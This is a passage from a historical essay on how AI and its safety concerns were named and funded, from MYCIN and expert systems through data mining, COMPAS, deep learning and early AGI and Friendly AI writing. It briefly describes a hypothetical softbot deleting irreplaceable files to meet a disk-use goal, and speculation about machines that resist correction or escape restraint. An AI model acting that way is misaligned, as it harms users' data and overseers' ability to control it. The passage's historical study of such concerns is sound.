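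In their example, the dose of the chemotherapy drug Cytoxan depended on three yes-or-no questions: whether the patient's blood counts called for a reduction, whether this was the first cycle of treatment, and whether it was the first cycle after significant radiation. The checker listed all eight combinations of answers and found two with no rule, including one for a patient in the first cycle whose blood counts called for a lower dose. It also found two rules that gave different doses in the same situation. It then proposed a missing rule with the dose left blank for a cancer specialist to fill in.

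This works very well for finding a certain kind of mistake, but the checker can't tell whether a dose is medically right. It can also flag gaps that don't matter, because some combinations, such as a pregnant man, are impossible. John McCarthy found that MYCIN failed to reject an impossible combination. It accepted his statement that a sample of amniotic fluid had come from a male patient.

Some of MYCIN's problems came from how it combined evidence, so the program could go wrong even if every rule was correct. The original version added up the evidence for and against a conclusion separately, then subtracted one from the other. Eight or nine good rules could bring the support for an infection to 0.999, and a single contrary rule at 0.8 would then cut it to 0.199. MYCIN ignored conclusions below 0.2, so one piece of contrary evidence could cancel any number of supporting ones. The team changed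 the formula in about 1977.

The certainty factors also contained value judgments. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* describes a rule for burned patients that suggested treating for the bacterium *Pseudomonas* and left out other organisms that also infect burns. The specialists gave *Pseudomonas* extra weight because it is often fatal and resists common antibiotics. That was sensible, but someone reading the rule would see only a number and couldn't tell how much of it reflected the probability of a *Pseudomonas* infection and how much the danger of missing one.

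### The test against doctors

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) reports an unusually careful test. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult cases of meningitis from a county hospital's records. MYCIN and eight people each prescribed treatment for every case, working from a written summary. The eight were five infectious-disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student, none of whom had worked on the project. Including the treatment the patient had actually received, there were ten prescriptions per case.

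Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all the prescriptions without knowing who had written each one or that one prescriber was a computer. They called a prescription acceptable if it matched their own choice or was a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases accepted by most judges (of 10) | Cases where treatment missed a treatable cause |
|---|---|---|---|
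| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Best-rated faculty specialist | 62.5% | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty specialists, average | 55.5% | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, but it beat the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80. With only ten cases, this suggests that it did about as well as the faculty. The judges also disagreed with one another, which is why they rejected a third of MYCIN's prescriptions. In one case, four judges marked MYCIN down for prescribing penicillin alone, the same treatment the other four had chosen.

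The test also left out part of a doctor's job. Someone else had examined the patients and written the summaries, so MYCIN didn't have to identify symptoms. Still, its builders had set out to automate the choice of drug, and the program did that well.

Doctors never used MYCIN routinely. The team had planned to try it on hospital wards but never did, and retired the medical knowledge base in 1978, the year before the evaluation came out. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the last chapter of the team's book about MYCIN, lists reasons, most of them mundane. Doctors had to type answers to 50 or 60 questions for each consultation, and some of the questions asked for data already stored on other computers in the same building. The program needed expensive machines that hospitals didn't have. It covered only a few kinds of infection, and doctors preferred to phone a colleague.

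Funding was also a factor. The National Institutes of Health paid for the first three years. After that, the team could get funding only for the AI research, from the National Science Foundation, the Office of Naval Research and DARPA (formerly ARPA). The medical collaborators were also moving on to other things.

Legal responsibility was part of the problem, because a doctor who follows advice without understanding it may be negligent. But there is no sign that anyone stopped MYCIN because they thought it was dangerous. Its builders had believed that doctors would adopt a program if it was good enough, a belief they later called naive.

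### Japan, DARPA and the boom

Businesses were more interested than doctors. The showpiece was XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University designed for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). It started with 480 rules and turned customers' orders for computers into lists of parts that fitted together. DEC said XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. One entrepreneur recalled that new expert-system companies seemed to appear every week. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) cites estimates that around $1 billion was invested in 1985.

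Governments joined in because they feared competition from Japan. In 1981 the Japanese government announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year, $500 million plan for new computers and AI software. Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford professor who had done most to promote expert systems, gave a keynote at the announcement and praised the project. According to Garvey, he then toured American computer science departments at his own expense to warn them about it. In a 1983 book with Pamela McCorduck, he argued that Japan would dominate the world's "knowledge industry" unless the United States started a large project of its own.

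Garvey points out that the Japanese plan was for basic research and included no commercial products. The warning still prompted American companies to form a research consortium, Britain to start the $500 million Alvey program, and Europe to put $1.5 billion over five years into a program called ESPRIT. Officials now took seriously the risk that somebody else would get the technology first. Weizenbaum, reviewing the book, wrote that 25 years earlier leading American researchers had described the supposed Japanese ambitions as nearly achieved.

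DARPA responded in 1983 with the Strategic Computing Initiative, whose name did not mention AI. It asked for about $600 million over the first five years, and Garvey describes the whole program as a decade-long, billion-dollar effort. DARPA promised the armed services particular machines, including a self-driving vehicle. It assumed that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision were ready for large-scale use and mainly needed faster computers, which turned out to be far too optimistic.

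### Unreliable machines in war

The best-known attack on the program came from Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), a group that computer scientists in Palo Alto had started in 1981 out of concern about nuclear war. In 1984 three of its members, Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman, published an assessment of DARPA's plan. They were not hostile to computers, and Ornstein had helped build the ARPANET, the military network that preceded the internet.

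Their argument was about reliability. A program depends on its designers' assumptions about the situations it will meet, and war is full of situations that nobody expected. Nobody can thoroughly test a battle system outside battle. They argued that adding AI would not remove this limit, because an expert system also depends on what its designers thought of. They added that talk of intelligent machines would encourage commanders to trust computers with decisions they would otherwise make themselves.

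CPSR found a frightening example in DARPA's own plan, which suggested that defense against nuclear missiles would have to happen so fast that people would probably rely almost completely on automated systems. Wiener had raised the same worry about speed, but he had been thinking of machines that could beat their makers, while CPSR was afraid of machines that were not capable enough for the job.

Soldiers also make terrible decisions in unexpected situations, so the critics needed to show that computers would be worse. They had some evidence from recent accidents. In November 1979 data from a simulated Soviet attack appeared on the screens of the American missile-warning system, and in 1980 a faulty chip caused more false alarms. Officers worked out each time that no missiles were coming, but an automatic system with no rule for recognizing training data might not have.

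These accidents and the tension of the early 1980s explain CPSR's concern better than any change of name does. The group would have made the same complaint about ordinary software that controlled nuclear weapons. CPSR was also very small compared with the DARPA program it criticized. It relied on members' dues and private donations, and DARPA had no reason to fund people who said its plan wouldn't work.

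### Paying to find bad rules

Funders did pay for a narrower kind of safety work. By 1985, a program called CHECK could examine systems built with software from the aerospace company Lockheed. *Checking an Expert Systems Knowledge Base for Consistency and Completeness* explains that it looked for the faults the Stanford checker had looked for, plus several others, such as rules that led in circles. DARPA paid for software to check the knowledge bases of systems it sponsored. *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems* groups the faults under redundancy, ambivalence (rules that conflict), circularity and deficiency.

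The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for power companies, paid a contractor to write guidelines for checking expert systems and conventional software. The guidelines, published in eight volumes in 1995, treated much of an expert system as conventional software that engineers could test with standard methods. They reserved special methods for the knowledge base.

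The cost of this checking is unknown, but it was surely a small fraction of what governments and companies spent on building the systems. The checking also did little to address CPSR's objection, because a checker that can find a contradiction between two rules about an incoming missile still can't show that the enemy will behave as the rules assume.

John Fox, who ran a computing laboratory at the Imperial Cancer Research Fund, a British charity, went further. He argued in the 1990s that a medical system with a sound knowledge base could still give dangerous advice, because patients develop problems that its designers did not foresee. He wanted systems to have general knowledge about safety as well, and to use it to check for hazards while they ran. One safety principle might be to avoid adding a treatment that worsens the side effects of another. Fox's proposal is closer to what people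 now call AI safety than anything else in the expert-system period, although people still had to write the safety principles themselves.

### "The Dark Ages of AI"

AI researchers worried about a different disaster, the collapse of their own field. In August 1984 the American Association for Artificial Intelligence held a panel called "The Dark Ages of AI" at its annual meeting. Drew McDermott of Yale University (not the McDermott who designed XCON) described a "deep unease" among researchers who thought expectations were too high. He asked the audience to imagine that within five years Strategic Computing would collapse, the Japanese would give up, every startup would fail, and nobody could get money for anything connected with AI.

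The scenario ended with the prediction that "everybody hurriedly changes the names of their research projects to something else." McDermott said that some people called this the "AI Winter". The phrase came from "nuclear winter", the theory that smoke and soot from a nuclear war would freeze the planet. AI researchers were using it to describe a loss of funding in the same year that CPSR warned about computers starting a nuclear war. McDermott's warning about exaggerated promises was correct, and people who lose their funding can't do safety work either.

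Much of the scenario McDermott had called unlikely happened. DARPA dropped its self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987 and moved its computing money toward high-performance machines for numerical work. Cheaper general-purpose workstations removed the need for special computers to run AI programs. Companies that sold "shells", expert systems without any rules, discovered that customers wanted the rules, since working those out was the expensive part.

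Keeping the rules up to date was expensive too. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its expert systems. Companies that had bought systems to save on experts had to hire a different kind of expert to maintain them. The systems were also brittle, meaning they became unreliable at the edge of what their rules covered, and they could not learn. Senator adds that many automated only a small part of somebody's job. Diagnosis, for example, is hard, but doctors spend most of their time on other things.

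These failures were all commercial or technical. Customers left because the products cost too much for what they did. No famous accident turned the public against expert systems, and the work on checking them neither caused nor prevented the crash.

### The comparison with language models

Senator wrote soon after OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025 and used this history to ask what might happen to the boom in large language models. Both booms relied on special hardware and produced a large amount of research on one technique. The AAAI conference had eight papers with "expert" in the title in 1980. Two of its papers mentioned large language models in 2023, and 264 did in 2025. Senator also quotes a finding that 95 percent of companies' pilot projects with generative AI were failing.

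Senator sees three ways for a boom to end. In "disillusionment", expectations collapse, and researchers start describing their work as "decision support" or "optimization" to avoid the term AI. In "realism", people learn what the technology is good for and use it as part of larger systems. In "explosion", the technology transforms the world as promised, as the internet did. Senator hopes for a version of realism but doesn't rule out explosion.

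The comparison is weak as a forecast. Expert systems failed largely because people had to write and maintain every rule by hand, whereas language models get their knowledge from text, and a customer can try one without hiring a knowledge engineer. Language models have also improved greatly since the paper was written, while expert systems never moved beyond narrow specialties. Senator puts corporate investment in AI at more than $252 billion in 2024, dozens of times the expert-system figure even after adjusting for inflation. That spending could still end in a financial crash, but investors can lose heavily on a technology that works, as many did with the internet.

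Comparing expert systems with language models is more useful for thinking about risk. Senator notes that a language model's knowledge is spread over a huge number of weights that are difficult or impossible for people to examine. Nobody can find a faulty rule in such a model and correct it. Expert systems looked manageable because people could inspect their handwritten rules, but those rules also made the systems too expensive to maintain.

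### Business logic and the European definition

The rules themselves survived in other software. Senator reports that Oracle and other database companies built rule processing into their products, where it became an ordinary feature. Programmers now talk about "business rules" or "business logic", such as a bank's conditions for approving a loan. Some companies switched terms explicitly. Neuron Data sold an expert-system tool called Nexpert in the 1980s, later turned to business-rules software, and renamed itself Blaze. The credit-scoring company FICO ended up owning the product.

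McDermott predicted this kind of relabeling, though the name probably wasn't the main reason the technique did better the second time. A rule inside a database can use the company's data directly, while doctors had to type data into MYCIN. But the AI effect applies here too. A customer who is refused a loan because of a bad rule complains about the bank or its computer, not about AI.

Under the European Union's AI Act, whether to call these programs AI is a legal question. The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that has some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The system may learn after deployment but doesn't have to. According to the Act's preamble, inference includes working from knowledge that people have encoded. The preamble excludes systems that just carry out operations automatically using rules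 defined only by people.

Those two statements are hard to distinguish, since people also defined all of MYCIN's rules. In February 2025 the European Commission issued non-binding guidelines on the definition. They give early expert systems for medical diagnosis as an example of AI, because these reason from encoded knowledge to a conclusion about a patient. MYCIN, which its builders had retired 47 years earlier, would therefore count as AI. The guidelines exclude basic data processing with fixed instructions and some programs that use classical search methods, such as a chess program that looks ahead and scores positions by a formula. By that standard, a version of Samuel's checkers player with its weights fixed by hand might not qualify as AI.

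Business logic is a borderline case. A program that chains hundreds of rules together to assess an insurance claim looks a lot like MYCIN, unlike a single test of whether a customer's income exceeds a limit. The guidelines set no threshold for the number of rules and instruct people to judge each system by its characteristics.

How much inference a system does is a poor guide to how much harm it can cause. From 2015 Australia's government ran a scheme called Robodebt to find people it had overpaid in welfare. The scheme averaged each person's yearly income over the year, as if everyone earned the same amount every two weeks, and wrongly demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people. The rule was wrong, and anyone who read it could have seen the problem. If a European government used such a simple calculation today, the AI Act would probably not cover it.

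## Machine learning, data mining and big data, 1990 to 2016

The usual evidence that researchers dropped the name AI is one sentence by John Markoff, a New York Times reporter. In October 2005, after five robot vehicles finished a 132-mile course in the Nevada desert, Markoff wrote that AI was re-emerging. He recalled that at its low point, some computer scientists and software engineers had avoided the term "for fear of being viewed as wild-eyed dreamers".

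Markoff's account is thin evidence, because he didn't say who avoided the term or how many did, and he was describing a period that was already ending. The business press was more specific. In 2007 The Economist quoted an entrepreneur, Alex Castro, as saying that the term "voice recognition" put investors off because, like "artificial intelligence", it reminded them of systems that had failed. A year earlier the Pittsburgh Business Times had reported a similar worry about the word "robotics". The stigma was real, but it affected other names too, and it mattered most to people who were asking for money.

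Haigh's conference figures fit this account. Attendance was close to its low point in the late 1990s, so anyone naming a startup then had good reason to avoid the term AI. But the figures are harder to reconcile with the idea that machine-learning researchers left AI because of the stigma, since their main meeting, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS), began in 1987, only a year after attendance peaked. Neural-network researchers had already been shut out of the AI community and needed another place to meet.

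Machine-learning specialists still stayed away from AI conferences in later years. Haigh reports in Communications of the ACM that Michael Wooldridge, who chaired the main European AI conference in 2011, tried to recruit them for its program committee and found that few were interested. Attendance at AI conferences had nearly recovered by then, but the specialists didn't need Wooldridge's conference because they had their own, which was growing much larger than the AAAI's. Some people hid the name AI from investors, but many machine-learning researchers had never used it.

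### From rules to data

The methods were also different. A speech recognizer can't easily tell "recognize speech" from "wreck a nice beach" by sound alone. IBM's speech group, led by Fred Jelinek, dealt with this by counting words. Its program looked for the sequence of words *W* that made this product as large as possible:

*P(W) × P(A | W)*

Here *A* is the recorded sound. *P(A | W)* is the probability that somebody saying *W* would make that sound, and *P(W)* is the probability that somebody would say *W*. The program estimated *P(W)* from how often words follow one another in a large body of text. People talk about recognizing speech more often than about wrecking beaches, so the program could choose correctly without any information about what the words mean.

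Large bodies of text were hard to find. IBM's best source was 100 million words of legal documents transcribed while it was defending itself in an antitrust case. By 1984 IBM's system could reliably transcribe speech with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, although a mainframe took all night to process a sentence. Jelinek joked that the system improved every time he fired a linguist. By about 1992, statistical methods had displaced hand-written rules in research on parsing sentences.

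Researchers who kept the name AI were also adopting statistical methods. Judea Pearl, of the University of California, developed Bayesian networks, which connect beliefs by probabilities and update them as evidence arrives. In 1995 Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig gave probability a central place in *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which became the standard undergraduate textbook.

Other researchers began holding workshops on "knowledge discovery in databases" in 1989, and "data mining" became the more common name in the 1990s. Statisticians had used that phrase as an insult, for searching through data until a pattern turned up by chance. "Big data" caught on around 2010. The new names drew attention to the records, whereas "expert system" had drawn it to the specialist whose knowledge was in the rules. This made it natural to ask whose records these were and who was allowed to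 search them, though those questions would probably have come up anyway, because by 2000 companies were storing people's purchases, phone calls and web clicks on a scale that had been impossible in MYCIN's day.

### The call for safe softbots

Some AI researchers were still worried about what machines might do. Weld and Etzioni (1994) issued what they called a call to arms in *The First Law of Robotics*. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. In their example, someone tells a "softbot", a software robot, to bring disk use below 90 percent, and it does so by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody had backed up.

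This is Wiener's bottle factory on a smaller scale. Unlike Wiener, Weld and Etzioni offered a mechanism. The user gives the softbot a "dont-disturb" constraint, such as never deleting a file that isn't on backup tape. Whenever the softbot considers adding an action to its plan, it compares the action's effects with every constraint. If it finds a conflict, it has four options:

- It can go ahead if the harmful condition was already true before it started.
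- If the harm happens only under certain circumstances, it can make sure that those circumstances don't arise.
- It can add another action that removes the conflict.
- It can refuse the action and look for another way to reach the goal.

In the disk example, the first two options don't apply, so the softbot must either back the file up or leave it alone. Dont-disturb constraints override the user's orders. Under a weaker kind of constraint, called "restore", the softbot must clean up after itself, for instance by recompressing files after reading them, unless this conflicts with an order.

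Because a dont-disturb constraint forbids only new violations, the softbot doesn't have to repair whatever was wrong when it arrived, and no set of such constraints can contradict itself. However, the method relied on unrealistic assumptions. The softbot had to know everything relevant about its world, nobody else could change anything while it worked, and every action had to have a predictable result. Users also had to think of possible harms in advance.

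The call got a modest response, some of it with military funding. The Office of Naval Research and the National Science Foundation had helped pay for the original paper. Diana Gordon of the Naval Research Laboratory then extended the idea to agents that learn, in *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, published in a journal in 2000. Gordon represented an agent's plan as a set of states with rules for moving between them, so a program could check every state the agent might reach for violations. But the agent has to repeat the search each time it learns something. Gordon proved that certain kinds of learning can never break certain kinds of constraint and therefore need no new search. For other kinds, Gordon designed faster checks, one of which ran up to half a billion times faster than repeating the full search.

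Pynadath and Tambe (2001) called *Revisiting Asimov's First Law* "A Response to the Call to Arms". The contents page of AAAI's *Safe Learning Agents*, from a 2002 symposium, lists ten papers, including "User-Agent Value Alignment", a title similar to a phrase that AI safety researchers made famous more than a decade later. Another contributor argued that reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, was a poor basis for safe systems because nobody could predict what the program would learn.

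Safety work on machines that act for people was funded but stayed small. Softbots never became common enough to cause a famous disaster. The learning programs that spread in those years mostly ranked web pages, filtered spam or scored loan applicants, and none of those tasks required planning. Etzioni did not become an advocate for the larger fear about superintelligence. In 2016 he argued that most experts put superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon. *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, a reply in MIT Technology Review, objected that a distant catastrophe can still be worth preparing for.

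### Total Information Awareness

The best-known fight over data mining was about the government's use of it. In January 2002, four months after the September 11 attacks, DARPA set up an Information Awareness Office under John Poindexter, a retired admiral. Its main project was Total Information Awareness (TIA), a prototype that would combine translation, database searches and pattern recognition to find terrorists before they attacked. One component looked for links among people, places and events. DARPA budgeted about $54 million for TIA itself over three years and said its tests used only legally obtained intelligence or made-up data.

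Critics expected the government to run the finished system on everyone's credit-card bills and medical records, and they doubted that it would work. Suppose that 1,000 of 300 million people are terrorists, and that a system flags 99 percent of them but only 1 percent of everyone else. It would flag 990 terrorists and about 3 million innocent people, so only about one in 3,000 of the people flagged would be a terrorist.

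In its May 2003 *Report to Congress regarding the Terrorism Information Awareness Program*, DARPA changed the program's name from "Total Information Awareness", explaining in a footnote that the old name had given some people the impression that DARPA wanted to build dossiers on US citizens. The report also described privacy research, including audit trails that would record who had searched for what, and a way to hide people's identities until an analyst got permission to see them.

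Critics also objected to the new name. Barry Steinhardt of the American Civil Liberties Union said in the group's *Pentagon Releases Report on Cyber-Surveillance System's Privacy Threat* that the government was selling an Orwellian program "in such an Orwellian manner". The digital-rights group EFF (2003) found little concern for the data's accuracy in DARPA's report, and no mention of accountability to the people the data described.

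Congress ended the program that September. The Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003) cut off money for the program under either name and for "any successor program", which would cover a third name.

The change from Total Information Awareness to Terrorism Information Awareness (TIA) comes unusually close to a case where only the name changed, and the new name didn't help. It isn't a clean test of the name's effect, because the change was public and the old name had already hurt the program. The word "Total" helped opponents, as did the logo of the office that ran the program, which showed an all-seeing eye on a pyramid looking down at the Earth. Opponents could also point to the record of the office's director, John Poindexter. A jury had convicted him of lying to Congress in the Iran-Contra affair, although an appeals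 court threw out the verdict. The office had also planned an online market where people could bet on events such as terrorist attacks. Senator Ron Wyden, who led the opposition, said in Government Executive's *Congress funds Defense, kills Terrorism Information Awareness* (2003) that the betting site gave him another reason to press for an end to TIA.

Some of the work continued under names that the public didn't know. The law exempted counterterrorism tools used in foreign intelligence and described them in a classified annex. *Pentagon's terrorism research lives on at other agencies* (Sniffen, 2004) reported that some of TIA's projects had moved to intelligence offices. According to *NSA Warrantless Wiretapping and Total Information Awareness* (Schneier, 2006), two main components moved to a research office at the National Security Agency and became "Basketball" and "Topsail". A news report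 quoted by TeachPrivacy suggests that the agency may have cut or dropped the privacy research after the move. If so, the critics helped end the part of the program that addressed their complaint. The code names avoided criticism because they were secret, so they don't show that a gentler name would have calmed anyone.

The label "data mining" entered law with the Federal Agency Data Mining Reporting Act of 2007, which requires agencies to tell Congress each year about searches that look for suspicious patterns instead of starting with a particular suspect. Officials and legislators had accepted surveillance as a credible risk. They were worried about what people in government would do with the software, not about losing control of it.

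### COMPAS and two kinds of fairness

The next big argument began in May 2016, when the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica published an investigation of COMPAS, a program that scored defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they were to commit new crimes. Judges in several states consulted the scores when deciding on bail or sentences. The program based them on criminal records and answers to a questionnaire, which did not ask about race.

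Julia Angwin and colleagues at ProPublica used a public-records request to get the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They then checked who faced new charges within two years. They treated a score of 5 or more as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
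| Did not reoffend, but had a higher-risk score | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Reoffended, but had a low-risk score | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Had a higher-risk score and did reoffend | 63% | 59% |

The second row, which made the headlines, shows that among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have received a higher-risk score. The third row shows the opposite error, which favored white defendants.

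Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, pointed out that about six in ten people with higher-risk scores reoffended in either racial group, so a score meant roughly the same thing whatever the defendant's race. It said that ProPublica had ignored the groups' different rates of reoffending. Three criminal-justice researchers made a similar case in a rejoinder, "False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses". These doubters treated the concern as a statistical mistake rather than as science fiction or marketing, so both sides could argue from the same data.

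Both sides had their numbers right. Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, showed later in 2016 why the numbers conflict:

*FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)*

The symbols apply to one group of people at a time:

- *p* is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend.
- *FPR*, the false positive rate, is the share of those who don't reoffend whom the program wrongly flags as higher risk.
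- *FNR*, the false negative rate, is the share of those who do reoffend whom the program fails to flag.
- *PPV*, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who go on to reoffend.

An example shows where this comes from. In a group of 1,000 people with a base rate of 50 percent, 500 will reoffend. With an FNR of 0.3, the program flags 70 percent of them, or 350. With a PPV of 0.6, those 350 are 60 percent of everyone flagged, so the program flags about 583 people in total, 233 of them by mistake. The other 500 people won't reoffend, so the false positive rate is 233/500, or about 47 percent.

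If the PPV and FNR stay the same but the base rate falls to 30 percent, the program flags 210 of the 300 people who will reoffend. It flags 350 people in total, 140 of them by mistake. Since 700 people won't reoffend, the false positive rate is only 20 percent. The PPV and FNR are equal in both groups, but the false positive rate is more than twice as high in the group with the higher base rate.

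If two groups have different base rates, an imperfect program can't give both the same positive predictive value, false negative rate and false positive rate at once. This limit applies to human predictions too, such as a judge's guesses about who will reoffend.

The formula doesn't determine which measure to equalize. A defendant who would not have reoffended cares about the chance of being wrongly flagged as high risk, which is ProPublica's measure. A judge looking at a high score cares about how likely it is to be right, which is Northpointe's. To equalize the false positive rates, a court might have to use a different cutoff for each race, which would be hard to defend under American law. All the analyses also counted new charges, not new crimes. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same behavior, part of the difference in base rates comes from policing.

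### What the new names made measurable

Machine-learning researchers were well prepared for this kind of argument. They normally judge a program by holding back some examples during training, then counting its mistakes when it predicts the answers. Splitting those mistakes by race or sex takes a few minutes. Data-mining researchers had started to do this years before ProPublica. Dino Pedreschi and colleagues presented "Discrimination-aware Data Mining" at the field's main conference in 2008.

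Researchers could count the wrong predictions COMPAS had made about defendants, but nobody had comparable data on loss of control, such as records of machines that people had failed to switch off. A COMPAS score also has no effect until a judge acts on it, so terms like "false positive" have no obvious use in describing a machine that resists correction.

This gap came mostly from the popularity of programs that only made predictions, and less from the name "machine learning." Samuel had used the name in 1959 for a checkers program that chose its own moves, and reinforcement learning, which is also machine learning, deals with programs that pursue a goal. In 2016 researchers translated worries about control into those terms. Discrimination also had a legal vocabulary that loss of control lacked. Since 1971 American courts had recognized that a hiring test can discriminate illegally even if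 nobody intended it to, and officials had long compared pass rates between groups. COMPAS was hardly a product of the new methods, as statisticians had been predicting who would break parole since the 1920s.

Two White House reports from 2016 allow a more direct comparison of names. The first, published in May, was on "big data" and civil rights, and looked at credit, hiring, college admissions and criminal justice. The second, published in October, was on "artificial intelligence". It also covered fairness, but it discussed superintelligent machines as well, and concluded that long-term concerns about them should have little effect on current policy. The same administration wrote both reports within five months, so new technology can't explain much of the difference. But the first report had civil rights in its title, so there was no reason for it to discuss superintelligence. The comparison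 suggests, but doesn't prove, that the name AI put superintelligence on the agenda.

### Who paid for fairness research

Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt organized the first workshop on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency in Machine Learning at NIPS in December 2014. Companies indirectly funded some of the early work by employing several of the researchers. Hardt was at IBM, and Cynthia Dwork, who had helped write an influential mathematical definition of fairness, was at Microsoft. Microsoft also gave the first money to Data & Society, a research institute that opened in New York in 2014, and the National Science Foundation supported a Council for Big Data, Ethics, and Society there. The Ford and MacArthur foundations paid for work on technology and civil rights, and ProPublica depended on donations.

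Accidents also drew attention to the risks. In 2015 Google's photo software labeled pictures of two Black people as gorillas, and the company apologized. No softbot had embarrassed a rich company in this way. Companies now had a commercial reason to care about such errors, but not about distant risks.

Funders changed their terms to follow the fashion. In 2019 the National Science Foundation and Amazon announced a joint program worth up to $20 million for much the same kind of research and called it "Fairness in Artificial Intelligence".

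### "Deep learning"

Neural networks needed a new name more than most techniques did. By the 1990s they had twice failed to live up to expectations, and IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* describes them as academically unfashionable. They were still useful, and from 1996 the company NCR built a Bell Labs network into its commercial check-reading machines. But neural networks needed more data and computing power than most people had.

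Geoffrey Hinton kept working on neural networks at the University of Toronto. He had left the United States partly because he objected to American computer scientists' role in the "Star Wars" missile-defense program. From 2004, a Canadian research institute funded a small group that he led. He promoted the work as "deep learning" because the networks had many layers between input and output. "Deep" also suggests profundity, which probably added to the name's appeal.

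The name "deep learning" did mark something new at first. In 2006 Hinton and two colleagues showed how to train a network with many layers by preparing it one layer at a time before showing it any correct answers. But AlexNet, the network that made deep learning famous, skipped that step. Hinton's students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever built it with him for the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs learned from more than a million labeled photographs and then sorted new ones into 1,000 categories.

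AlexNet got 15 percent wrong, and the runner-up 26 percent. An answer counted as wrong if the correct label wasn't among the program's five best guesses. AlexNet had 650,000 artificial neurons and ran on graphics chips designed for video games. Almost every entrant used neural networks the following year, and by 2017 many had error rates of around 5 percent, so the organizers ended the contest, IEEE Spectrum reports.

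A better name may have helped Hinton's group survive until the data and chips arrived, but it doesn't explain why the other ImageNet entrants then switched to neural networks. They switched because they had lost by 11 percentage points, and they would surely have done so even if Krizhevsky had called the program a pattern recognizer.

### AI comes back

Companies soon decided that "AI" sounded better. Facebook opened an AI research laboratory in 2013, and Google bought the London company DeepMind in 2014. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in March 2016. DARPA announced a program on "Explainable Artificial Intelligence" the same year because nobody could explain why a deep network had reached its answer. In 2018 Google renamed its research division Google AI, although many of the same people were doing the same work.

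In 2019 the investment firm MMC Ventures examined 2,830 European startups classified as AI companies and found no evidence in 40 percent of cases that AI was an important part of the product. Outside analysts had classified some of these companies as AI startups without the companies claiming it themselves. But the firm also found that AI startups raised 15 to 50 percent more money than other software companies, so a company had little reason to correct a mistaken label.

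Regulators began to punish companies that lied about AI. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for false claims about their use of it. Delphia had falsely claimed that it fed its clients' data into machine-learning software to choose investments. That September the Federal Trade Commission announced five cases, one of them against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing whether its output was as good as a human lawyer's.

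These agencies used ordinary rules against fraud and misleading advertising, which would also have applied to false claims about an expert system. The accusation could be that the claimed AI did not exist. In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with defrauding investors. Saniger had raised more than $40 million by saying that AI completed customers' purchases, but according to the indictment, people at a call center in the Philippines did most of the work.

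## Friendly AI, AGI and superintelligence, 1997 to 2016

While most researchers called their work machine learning or data mining, a few people at the edge of the field wanted a name for machines that could do anything a person can. Some of them hoped to build such machines, some feared them, and several did both.

### Three new names

In 1997 Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote *Nanotechnology and International Security* for a conference on molecular nanotechnology, the idea of building products atom by atom. The paper contains the earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). Gubrud used the term for AI, conscious or not, that rivals or surpasses the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and can do essentially any industrial or military job that would otherwise need a human mind.

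Gubrud was worried about war. He argued that people had limited the pace of the Cold War arms race because they got tired and resisted being herded into senseless wars. An AGI running the factories and the army would not tire or resist. The danger would be greater if the factories could copy themselves. Gubrud thought that molecular factories might double in number every fifteen minutes, in which case a country that joined an arms race an hour late would start with a sixteenth of its rival's capacity. Each side would therefore want to start first. He knew the argument that machines would escape human control, but he was more frightened of superhuman technology divided between hostile countries. He proposed arms control and, eventually, an international security system.

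In the same year Nick Bostrom (1997), then a philosophy student at the London School of Economics, defined a "superintelligence" as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". The definition covers machines, networks and cultured brain tissue, and it leaves open whether any of them would be dangerous. Bostrom argued that a superintelligence would exist by about 2033.

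Of the three names, only "Friendly AI" described a solution. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. "Singularity" was the novelist Vernor Vinge's name for the point at which smarter-than-human machines make the future unpredictable. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) defined Friendly AI as the production of actions that benefit people and don't harm them, by AI systems advanced enough to make plans in the real world.

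Yudkowsky expected such systems to quickly improve themselves far past the human level. He therefore ruled out any safety method that relies on the machine having limited intelligence or believing something false, and he assumed that people could not restrain it by force. In his view, safety had to come from the machine's goals. He thought a list of rules would not be enough, because the programmers might get the rules wrong, and an ideal Friendly AI would do the friendly thing even if they did.

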